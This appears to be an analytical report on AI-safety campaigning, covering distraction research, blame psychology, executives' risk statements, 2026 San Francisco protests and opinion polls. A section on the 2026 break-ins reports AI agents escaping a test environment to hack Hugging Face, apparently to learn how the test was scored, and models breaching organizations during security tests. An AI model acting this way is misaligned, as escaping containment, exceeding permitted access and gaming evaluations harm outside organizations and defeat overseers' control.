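The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce worry about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them even rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. People thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

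In the second experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so about three would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The evidence against distraction is therefore good but not perfect.

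The bridge strategy needs concern to spread in the other direction, from chatbot deaths to a wider AI catastrophe, so this doesn't support it. If people who read about an asteroid still worry about traffic as much as before, that doesn't mean reading about a car crash will make them worry about asteroids. Worries that don't compete may still have no effect on each other.

Hoes and Gilardi came close to a direct test, because one group read only about present harms and then rated existential risks. Their article plots this group's ratings but doesn't discuss whether the headlines changed them. The data are public, so another researcher could check. Even a clear result wouldn't show how chatbot deaths affect concern about existential risks, because the experiments ran between February and June 2024, before the first chatbot-death suit, and a headline about biased software is a poor substitute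 for a story about a child's death.

A petition experiment would be a better test. It would randomly assign people to read about a chatbot suicide or something unrelated, then show them two petitions, one for protecting teenagers from chatbots and one for government testing of frontier systems. If the suicide story increased signatures only on the first petition, campaigners would know that concern about chatbots had not spread to frontier systems. A third group could read about the suicide together with an explanation of why the same company might lose control of a more powerful system. Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners have to make that connection explicitly, and the third group's response to the second petition would show whether doing so works.

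### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

The dispute over distraction is also about money and power, and experiments on headlines can't settle that part. A writer in Undark, a science magazine, asked why the people who build and profit from AI were leading the calls to worry about extinction. One answer was that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat costs them far less than fixing the harm their products do now. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes the related charge that wealthy countries' focus on existential risk attracts investment to the industry while poorer countries bear the harm.

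The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats Hoes and Gilardi's study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true," which overstates what the study shows. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully says the study counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to research funding, expert attention and regulators' priorities. A legislative committee has limited hearing days, so a hearing on extinction may well replace one on chatbots even if no voter's opinion changes.

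Still, the charge that companies benefit doesn't make the danger less real. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, takes its title from the idea that a large enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely. The charge also fits poorly with some of the companies' behavior. Trippenbach and colleagues describe new political funds in the United States that aim to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI. Companies may like the publicity from building something that could end the world, but binding limits on it would badly hurt their business. So critics have good reason to be suspicious of an executive who warns of extinction and asks for nothing specific, but much less reason to be suspicious of a campaigner who demands a law the executive opposes.

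### Using a death honestly

Others object that the bridge strategy misleads people. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction talks about suicide because it polls better, and the audience never learns what the campaign is for. The availability heuristic makes this worse, since Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that Adam's story leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be.

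Orlins's newsletter tells Adam's story and then promotes a Manhattan assemblymember's AI law as the way to "stop it." The best-known law that fits this description is Alex Bores's RAISE Act, which is mainly about catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. The safety plans and incident reports it requires might make OpenAI more careful in general, but it does not require a chatbot to respond differently to a suicidal teenager. A reader could support the law believing it would have saved Adam.

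Campaigners can answer the objection by saying openly that they have two worries, and by arguing that the same companies, under the same pressure to release products quickly, cause harm now and could cause a catastrophe later. This argument is honest if they believe it, and voters can accept the claim about present harm while rejecting the one about catastrophe. A good check is whether a campaigner would still support a child-safety law that did nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. A campaigner who wouldn't is using the children as a pretext, and opponents will probably say so.

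Using the families' grief is a more personal matter. Garcia chose to sue and testify, so it would be condescending to treat her as a victim of anyone who repeats her story. But she asked for specific things, and it would be a mistake to assume that she or any other parent supports a pause in AI development. Mathias Habib's father said AI is "beneficial to humanity" and will help cure cancer, but he objects to letting it talk to children.

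The people with AIDS who met in Denver wanted a say in decisions about their own disease, and bereaved parents have a similar claim to decide how campaigns use their children's deaths. Campaigners should ask a family before using its story for a cause the family has not taken up, and accept a refusal. They could lose some of their most moving stories this way, but they would avoid the far greater damage of a grieving parent publicly denouncing the campaign.

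## Naming AI companies and executives as responsible

Adam Raine's parents can accuse OpenAI of causing their son's death, while campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe accuse it of risking everybody's life, though no catastrophe has happened. Gamson thought indignation needs a human target, and AI companies have several well-known executives whose offices are easy to find. But people tend to blame a risk-taker less when nothing goes wrong.

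### Why blame usually needs a victim

The psychologist Kurt Gray argues that people understand a moral wrong as two roles, an agent who does harm and a patient who suffers it. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* summarizes the account he developed with Daniel Wegner, in which people credit the agent with planning and self-control, and the patient with feelings such as fear and hunger. *The ABC of moral development* calls the pair of agent and patient the fundamental unit of moral situations.

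People also condemn acts that seem to harm nobody, such as burning a flag in private. Gray argues that they usually have a victim in mind, even if others can't see one. If he is right, campaigners can raise concern before anyone has died, provided their listeners imagine somebody getting hurt. Executives easily fit the role of the agent who causes the harm, but "humanity" is harder to see as a victim because it is hard to picture as frightened or hungry. People could also come to see an AI system that seems to have its own plans as the agent, and the company as another victim.

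*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) compares two equally reckless drivers, Hal and Peter, who both drive drunk and lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a young girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least 2.5 years in prison, possibly 15.

If one such drive in 1,000 kills someone, then of 1,000 drivers who take the same risk with other people's lives, only one goes to prison for a death. That seems unfair to that driver, yet few people would fine Peter $250 for killing a child or imprison Hal for years for hitting a tree.

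To find out what drives these judgments, Cushman had people read short stories that varied three factors. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she expects the heat to burn her partner, whether she wants it to, and whether her partner gets burned or lets go in time. Some people rated how wrong the behavior was, and others rated how much blame it deserved. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each factor explained.

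| Factor | Ratings of wrongness | Ratings of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person expected harm | 62% | 50% |
| Whether the person wanted harm | 21% | 13% |
| Whether harm happened | 3% | 22% |

Luck hardly affects how wrong an act seems, but it matters a good deal for blame. A campaigner may therefore persuade people that building dangerous AI is wrong without making them want to blame anyone for it.

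The results also help campaigners answer the objection that no AI executive wants a catastrophe, because expecting to cause harm affected people's moral judgments more than wanting to. In Cushman's example, it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisoned, even if you don't want to hurt them. But Jenny either thought she would burn her partner or thought she wouldn't. Nobody in the stories thought there was a 5 percent chance of causing harm, which is closer to what AI executives believe.

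*Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) found a similar pattern with money. One player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. The "selfish" die gave the roller everything on four of its six faces, while the others made a fair or generous division more likely. The second player could then raise or lower the roller's winnings by up to $9. Choosing the selfish die rather than the fair one cost the roller $1.47 on average, while rolling a selfish result rather than a fair one cost $4.29, whichever die was used. Of 30 second players, 11 responded only to the result and none responded only to the choice of die.

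Some of them may just have wanted to even out the money. In another version, where the roller could not choose the die, a selfish result still cost the roller about $2 more than a fair one.

### What a confession can replace

A bad outcome can increase blame in two ways. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that people who learn of severe harm infer that the person responsible was more careless. They also punish that person more harshly, even after researchers account for that inference.

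Levy (2015) argues in *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* that humans evolved to treat harm as evidence of what someone was thinking. Harm is often good evidence of this, since careless people cause more accidents. But we already know that Hal and Peter were equally reckless, so the girl's death is no further evidence about Peter's state of mind. Levy therefore thinks we should ignore the intuition that Peter deserves more blame than Hal.

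If executives have said publicly that their work could kill everyone, campaigners can quote them to show what they believed, even if no disaster has happened. These statements can partly substitute for a victim. But harm also directly affects how severely people punish, whatever those responsible believed, and statements can't replace that effect.

Campaigners may also benefit from describing an AI company alongside another business that took a similar gamble and killed people, although nobody seems to have tested this with AI. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* found that the outcome affected blame only about half as much when the same people judged both the lucky and the unlucky version of a case, though it still affected how much punishment they wanted.

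### Does a name make people angrier?

Campaigners usually name Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rather than "the industry." *The Devil You Know* (Small and Loewenstein, 2005) seems to support this tactic. In its experiment, people punished an identified wrongdoer more than an unidentified one, even when they learned nothing meaningful about the person. Anger seemed to explain the difference.

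*The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, by Blanke and Twardawski, describes an experiment in which players could either put money into a common fund that benefited everyone or keep it and profit from the others' contributions. Those who had contributed could then spend money to punish those who hadn't.

The people who punished had therefore lost out themselves. In several later studies, onlookers were asked instead, and they were often more lenient toward an identified offender. One study found this for minor offenses such as littering, and another for accusations of sexual harassment. Blanke and Twardawski suggest that identifying the offender makes victims angrier but helps onlookers empathize with the offender, and they designed an experiment to test this.

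If they are right, naming Altman will anger people who feel he is endangering them personally. People who think the dispute over AI does not concern them may sympathize with him instead. Campaigners would need to convince people that they are at risk before telling them whom to blame.

### Endangerment without injury

Law and custom condemn people for risking others' lives, even if nobody gets hurt. A drunk driver owes a fine whether or not he hits anything. Most people would be angry with a neighbor who left a loaded gun where children play, even before a child found it.

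The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, makes it an offense to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury. Many American states have similar laws. Under the code, people act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient knows about the risk but isn't reckless, because there is a good reason to take it.

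That definition is a useful guide to the moral charge against AI executives, even if no prosecutor brings a case. Campaigners have to show that the executives know about the danger, that it is substantial, and that nothing justifies it.

But the law still treats endangerment as a lesser wrong than harm. Cushman and colleagues describe two brothers in Massachusetts who shoot at a rival. Jon tries to kill him and misses, and can expect five to ten years in prison. Matt only wants to scare him but kills him by accident, and receives a mandatory life sentence. Drunk-driving laws also rest on a long record of crashes, so a driver can't plausibly deny that driving drunk is dangerous. An AI executive can deny the danger much more easily, unless he has already admitted it.

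### What the executives have said

Campaigners accuse AI companies of knowingly imposing a risk of death on everyone without their consent. The evidence that the companies know of the risk is unusually good, because AI executives have described it in public, whereas tobacco and oil companies kept much of what they knew in internal documents.

- **February 2015:** Altman wrote on his blog, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity."
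- **May 2023:** Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
- **September 2025:** Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 percent.
- **June 2026:** Amodei wrote in a blog post, quoted by Financial Express (2026), that AI was creating "a perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power."

At a march in March 2026, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who leads the protest group Stop the AI Race, argued that the warning about AI came not only from researchers but also from "the lab CEOs themselves" (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*).

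The four statements don't all describe the same danger. In June 2026, Amodei was writing about people using AI to take power, not about a system that kills everyone. "Really, really badly" could include disasters that most of humanity survives, and the 2023 statement gives no probability.

They are also much better evidence of what the executives believed than of whether those beliefs were right. Evidence of belief is enough for the first part of the charge, but campaigners need other evidence that the risk is substantial. Conservatives in Engagious's focus groups were unconvinced when they heard that AI executives feared a catastrophe.

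### Four replies to the charge

Executives and their defenders have several answers, including that they are building AI to make it safer. Anthropic's leaders argue that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, so it is better for cautious companies to be at the front, where they can study the most advanced systems and influence the rules.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if only the less careful companies build advanced AI. A careful company that joins them might lower it to 8 percent by inventing safety methods that everyone adopts, or raise it to 12 percent by making its rivals hurry. The argument for joining works only in the first case, and nobody can measure which case we are in. The people making the argument also get rich if others accept it, which is a reason to have somebody else judge it.

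A company can also answer that if it stopped, others would carry on. That may be true, and it reduces how much difference a single company can make. But every company in the race can say the same, so if this were a complete excuse, nobody would be responsible for a race that several firms chose to enter.

Stop the AI Race designed its demand around the excuse that competition forces companies to continue. It asks every chief executive of a major AI lab to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. An executive who says that competition is the only reason to continue should find this promise easy to make. Verifying a pause would be hard, though, because each company would need to know that its rivals, including those in China, weren't secretly continuing.

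The third reply is that AI's benefits are large. In April 2026 Altman wrote that technological progress "can make the future unbelievably good," according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026). This reply should trouble campaigners more than they tend to admit. If AI would speed up the discovery of medicines, a long pause would lead to deaths, including those of some people who are already sick.

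But a pause needn't give up all of AI's benefits. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports that Stop the AI Race would let people keep using existing systems and would move researchers to narrower applications and safety work. A surgeon also needs the patient's consent, even for a promising operation. Nobody can get consent from 8 billion people individually, but societies usually make such decisions through legislatures rather than leaving them to the company that profits.

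Finally, many experts think the risk is tiny, and executives can reply that they aren't being reckless if those experts are right. An executive who has always dismissed the danger can say this sincerely, though campaigners may call the dismissal negligent. The reply doesn't help an executive who has put the chance of a terrible outcome at 25 percent, because other people's doubts about a danger don't excuse someone who thinks it may be real and takes the risk anyway.

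Motives also affect how people hear these replies. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment about a driver who causes an accident while speeding home. People judged him more reckless if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present, though he drove the same way. Campaigners who portray executives as greedy therefore influence how reckless the same risk seems, as do executives who talk about curing diseases.

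### Hunger strikes outside the labs

In early September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company quit the AI race. A few days later, Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's office in London, which he ended after about a week because of his health. Stop the AI Race says the DeepMind protest's main demand was a conditional pause.

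A hunger striker outside the building of the company he blames gives the campaign someone whom passers-by can see suffering. In Gray's terms, he voluntarily fills the missing role of patient, the one who is harmed. But people can reply that he is hurting himself, and that the company could end his hunger strike without making AI any safer.

Neither company agreed to stop. But in January 2026, when a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause, he answered, "I think so." This was not a formal commitment, and we can't tell whether the hunger strike influenced his answer. Stop The AI Race (2026) still used it on the event page for its March protest march, telling supporters that Hassabis was open to a conditional pause and asking for the same from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI.

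### Three marches in San Francisco

Stop the AI Race held marches in March, July and September 2026. Reports of their size vary a good deal.

| Date | Where the marchers went | Main demand | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, March 21 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | A promise from each chief executive to pause if the others do | From "dozens" to nearly 200 |
| Saturday, July 11 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | The same promise | From over 200 to about 400 |
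| Thursday, September 17 | OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall | A pause until stronger safeguards and international rules are in place | From about two dozen to "dozens" |

Campbell reported dozens of protesters at the March protest. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) put the number at nearly 200, as did Trazzi, who called the event the biggest AI safety protest in American history. The group's event page listed 189 people as attending. The lower figure may describe the crowd at the first stop, and people who register online don't always turn up.

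The July march was clearly bigger. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported from the scene that hundreds of people attended, and Financial Express put the number at about 400. The writer Robin Sloan, who marched, explained in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) that he would have stayed home if the march had been about the general idea that AI is bad, but he admired the "elegance" of its one demand. Some marchers had other complaints, including rents, layoffs and damage to the environment, and one sign read "Stop slop," a reference to low-quality AI content.

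By September the protesters had more demands. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, they wanted a global treaty and asked San Francisco to declare a local AI emergency. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted only about two dozen people at a gathering that Thursday morning. Most people work on Thursdays, which is a simpler explanation for the low turnout than the longer list of demands, though the list may have put some people off. The group had scheduled the march for the last day of Dreamforce, a technology conference that brought about 43,000 people to the city.

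None of these marches won the promise from the companies it named. In July, Financial Express reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had directly responded to the group's demand. Two months later, Krištopaitytė (2026) published *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. If that report is right, at least one company was taking the activists seriously enough to monitor them, though not to negotiate with them.

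### When an executive agrees with part of the demand

On September 12, five days before the third march, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on its pace, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too.

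Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, mentioned Amodei's call when announcing the march, which still went to Anthropic's office. The campaigners had a reason to go, because Amodei had endorsed slowing down but had not made the promise they wanted. But after his essay, they had to decide how to treat someone who had moved closer to their position.

More blame might move an executive further, but activists also need a proposal he can agree to. Larry Kramer's insults may have helped win Anthony Fauci's support for early access to AIDS drugs, but Fauci had something to support because other activists had a proposal ready.

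Blaming executives can also penalize those who are honest, because campaigners can quote their warnings about extinction against them. If the executives who give warnings are the ones who face marches and expletives (Trazzi led chants against both Altman and Amodei in July), lawyers at every AI company will advise silence. Campaigners would then lose their best evidence, and the public would lose warnings from people who know the systems well.

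Campaigners can avoid this by crediting the executive's warning and criticizing whatever the executive still refuses to do. Trazzi partly did this in September, when he said that industry leaders had asked the US government to regulate AI and that it had turned them down. That shifts some of the blame to officials, which is more accurate because companies can't pass laws or sign treaties.

We can't say whether the marches influenced Amodei. He wrote two months after the largest one, but also after a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and hacked other organizations.

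### Threats and violence

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to an exterior gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly threatened to burn down the building. When he appeared in court in July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported new information about his mental health.

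The suspect seems to have feared extinction. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an online essay in which he blamed the danger on "a few insecure men at the top" and praised warriors willing to kill for their ideas. He had also joined the public Discord forum of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. In December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act," and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

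PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had posted 34 messages in about two years but had no other involvement with the group. It banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, but stopped on realizing that investigators might need them. The group also argued that people with real fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to express them.

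Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already locked down its headquarters in November 2025, after a person once associated with another group, Stop AI, reportedly expressed interest in physically harming employees. Stop AI also condemned the April attack and said the suspect had never belonged to the group, as far as it knew.

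Altman responded by publishing a photograph of his husband and child, which he hoped would "dissuade the next person," according to Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack*. He was relying on researchers' finding that onlookers tend to be gentler with someone they can see as a person. He also called the fear of AI "justified," asked critics to tone down their rhetoric, and wrote that he had underestimated the power of words.

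One attack by a man who may have been ill isn't enough evidence that naming executives causes violence. But campaigners do face the danger that someone who believes a few identifiable men are about to kill everyone on Earth may see violence as self-defense. Besides promising nonviolence, as Stop The AI Race did for its march in March, a group has to explain why violence would be wrong and useless even if its warnings are true.

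The group's own demand provides much of that explanation, because it is based on the idea that no company can end the race alone. In July, Trazzi told the crowd that the companies "can't stop the race, unless other people stop." Hurting one executive would leave the competition in place, frighten the public and make every company less willing to talk. It is therefore safer, and probably more accurate, for a campaign to describe executives as people caught in a race who are still responsible for refusing a way out than to describe them as murderers.

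### Employees as targets and allies

Blaming a company also reaches its staff. AI employees have inside knowledge and companies need them, so campaigners have good reason to want them as allies. Former employees of AI labs joined the march in March, and people who work in AI joined the one in July. One of the July marchers, Aleesa Carbo, was a student in a research program whose graduates often work for companies such as Anthropic. She supported AI's potential but worried that the companies were moving too fast.

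Someone like Carbo might be put off by a crowd shouting obscenities about her future boss. Kupfer and colleagues cite evidence that people judge members of their own group more leniently and give outsiders less credit for a good excuse. Employees who see the marchers as outsiders may start defending an executive they had previously criticized.

In September, protesters asked employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit and push for international limits. Resignations could slow a company that struggles to replace skilled researchers, and people who have left can tell the public what they saw. However, the employees most likely to listen are those who already worry about safety, and if they all leave, the company keeps building with people who worry less. Campaigners could ask those who stay to urge their chief executive to make the conditional promise, which would be a much smaller sacrifice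 than quitting.

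## The AI break-ins and street protests of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI campaigners could at last point to something that had already gone wrong. AI systems had broken into the computers of real organizations, and the companies that built the systems admitted it, but nobody reported any deaths. If concern rose sharply afterwards, that would suggest that a frightening event can help a campaign in some of the ways a victim does. The polls allow only a rough test, and the cleanest comparison among them shows no rise in concern.

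### Break-ins without deaths

The best-known attack happened in July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents, but they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

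On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured security tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In another case, access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, may have exposed people's personal data.

The known victims were therefore companies and a government service, though anyone whose data leaked would also count as an identified victim. But few people feel sorry for a technology company, and a leaked record is a mild injury compared with a death.

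The break-ins were still useful to campaigners. They showed that AI systems could get out of a test and attack outsiders, a possibility skeptics had been able to dismiss as a forecast. The causal chain was short, and the companies had described much of it themselves. A company that suffered an attack could also show a court a concrete injury, which someone afraid of extinction lacks. None of this proved that an AI system could kill anyone, let alone everyone.

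### Three polls that only look like a trend

In June, 27 percent of American voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. In mid-September, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. By the end of September, 73 percent were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. A campaigner could chart these figures and claim that the break-ins had nearly tripled the fear of extinction.

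The chart would be wrong, because the pollsters asked three different questions. The June figure comes from Jain, whose poll asked whether extinction was likely. The next comes from a Politico survey of 2,064 adults, reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). There, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could have called it unlikely in June and a moderate risk in September without changing their mind.

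The 73 percent figure from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines people who were very concerned (38 percent) and somewhat concerned (35 percent). Quinnipiac asked whether they were concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten" human survival, which is a much weaker claim than that it will end the human race. When the polling firm YouGov asked in March about "a technology" that would cause the end of the human race, only 41 percent were concerned.

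### What identical questions show

The best comparison comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, before the break-ins, 55 percent expected more harm, up from 44 percent in April 2025. In September, after the break-ins, the figure was 53 percent. The two-point fall is smaller than the March poll's margin of error of 3.3 points, so opinion probably stayed about the same.

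Anger did rise, but over a much longer period. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans saying they were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. That should interest campaigners, since Gamson thought protest needs indignation as well as worry. But the later survey ran from July 5 to August 1, so some people answered before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and nearly all answered before Anthropic's disclosure. The survey also used volunteers from online panels instead of a random sample, although the researchers weighted the answers to match the population.

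A respondent who is angry about AI may have been thinking of a layoff, a child who cheats at school or a higher electricity bill rather than hackers.

Other pollsters have repeated questions over longer periods. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. According to TechSpot's *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI*, 71 percent of people in a June Pew survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64 percent two years earlier. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares fears of extinction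 in 2023 and 2026.

| Type | Question | Earlier readings | Latest reading | Can it isolate the July break-ins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 | Best available, but six months apart |
| Concern | AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 | No, a year apart |
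| Concern | AI may end humanity (YouGov) | 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives in 2023 | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in 2026 | No, three years apart |
| Concern | Technology could make my job obsolete (Saad) | 20% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 | No, a year apart |
| Concern | AI will lead to fewer jobs (TechSpot) | 64% in 2024 | 71% in June 2026 | No, both before July |
| Salience | AI is one of my top two issues (Jain) | None | 6% in June 2026 | No, a single reading before July |
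| Anger | I am angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% in late 2024 | 30% in July 2026 | No, the survey overlapped the break-ins |

### Why the break-ins can't take the credit

Even a clear jump between June and September would not show that the break-ins caused it. All Americans lived through the same summer, so there is no comparison group.

Many other events that summer could also have worried people. Politico began its survey on September 13, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the news. Someone who became worried that week may have been reacting to the warnings without ever having heard of Hugging Face.

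Most participants in Engagious's focus groups hadn't heard of the event, and many other people probably hadn't either. Suppose 30 percent of Americans heard about it, and one in ten of those people decided as a result that AI does more harm than good. The national share holding that view would rise by 3 points, too small a change for two ordinary polls to detect reliably. The flat Quinnipiac result rules out a large effect but not a small one. It is also consistent with the alarm in the focus groups, since an event can't frighten people who don't know about it.

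Party politics may explain some of the longer trends. In YouGov's figures, fear of extinction rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, though both groups could read about the same break-ins. Rutgers found that Democrats' confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent between late 2024 and August 2026, while Republicans' rose from 45 to 56 percent. The White House changed hands between those surveys, and people may have started to see AI as their own party's project or the other party's.

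The September polls also give reason to doubt that the break-ins changed what people fear. Quinnipiac asked which worried respondents more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Even after a summer of attacks by agents, 52 percent chose people and 33 percent chose agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that most Americans worried that AI would harm people on its own, but even more worried that people would use it to harm others. This fits Gray's account of blame, since a human criminal more obviously intends harm than software that attacked a website during a test.

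### Still a low priority

Concern about AI was high before the November midterm elections, but AI was not near the top of voters' priorities. An AP-NORC survey found the economy and living costs well ahead of it (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led the priorities in Gallup's October poll. Climate change, which already has victims, came last of the 11 topics in that poll, with 29 percent of voters calling it extremely important (UA.News, *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*).

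The September 11 attacks of 2001 moved opinion much further. In the month after, 46 percent of Americans named terrorism as the country's top problem, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). By August 2026, less than 1 percent did. The attacks killed thousands of people on live television, so this comparison alone can't show whether an event without deaths could have a similar effect.

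Energy prices are a more useful comparison. In January 2026, before the United States went to war with Iran, 43 percent of Americans were very concerned about the price of gasoline and energy. By early October the figure was 74 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026). Drivers were paying the higher prices themselves, so they didn't need to see a victim to become concerned. The attack on Hugging Face had no effect that most people could notice.

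In the same Pew survey, half of Americans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, close to the 48 percent who were very concerned about people being unable to find work. Half is a high figure, but it doesn't measure how many of them also feared extinction.

Repeating a question from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would better test whether the break-ins made extinction by AI seem more likely. In August 2025, YouGov let Americans choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. AI was chosen by 16 percent, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war, 34 percent for climate change and 22 percent for an asteroid. If the figure for AI rose sharply while the others stayed the same, the rise would be hard to explain by general pessimism.

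### London and the October walkout

Campaigners also called marches in London in February and November, and a walkout in more than 50 US cities on October 20.

The February march came five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the break-ins didn't start the protests. There is also little sign that they made later crowds bigger. San Francisco's July march took place before the public knew about the attack and was much bigger than the September one, which fell on a workday.

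We can't tell from the number of cities how many people joined the October walkout. If 50 cities took part, for example, turnout could have been 500 at ten people per city or 10,000 at 200 per city. The number of cities does suggest that the campaign had found local organizers across the country, as GASP had in the 1970s, although a one-day walkout needs only one keen volunteer in each city, while a chapter has to keep meeting month after month. October 20 was a Tuesday, so many people would have had to leave work or class to join, which is a stronger sign of commitment than agreeing with a pollster.

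### What could fill a crowd?

People with very different fears can join the same AI protest, as they did at the July march in San Francisco. Polls show how many people share each fear and so might protest over it, though not why a particular person marched.

| Fear | What Americans told pollsters in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 37% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so (September) |
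| Jobs | 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities, and 30% of workers were concerned that it could make their own job obsolete (March) |
| Surveillance and privacy | 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure (February), and 44% opposed the military using AI for surveillance (March) |
| Data centers | 65% opposed an AI data center in their community (March), and 72% did in a different poll (fall) |

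The privacy figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The two data center figures come from different pollsters, so they don't show that opposition grew.

The protests may show that warnings of catastrophe now attract their own following, and the polls offer some support for this. More than a third of Americans described the risk to humanity as significant or worse, and 48 percent in the Politico survey favored pausing AI development to reduce the risks. People also had a target for their anger, since 74 percent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

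But very few of these people have acted. The largest of the San Francisco marches drew about 400 people. If one in 1,000 of the Americans who see at least a significant risk had marched, the crowd would have been about 100,000.

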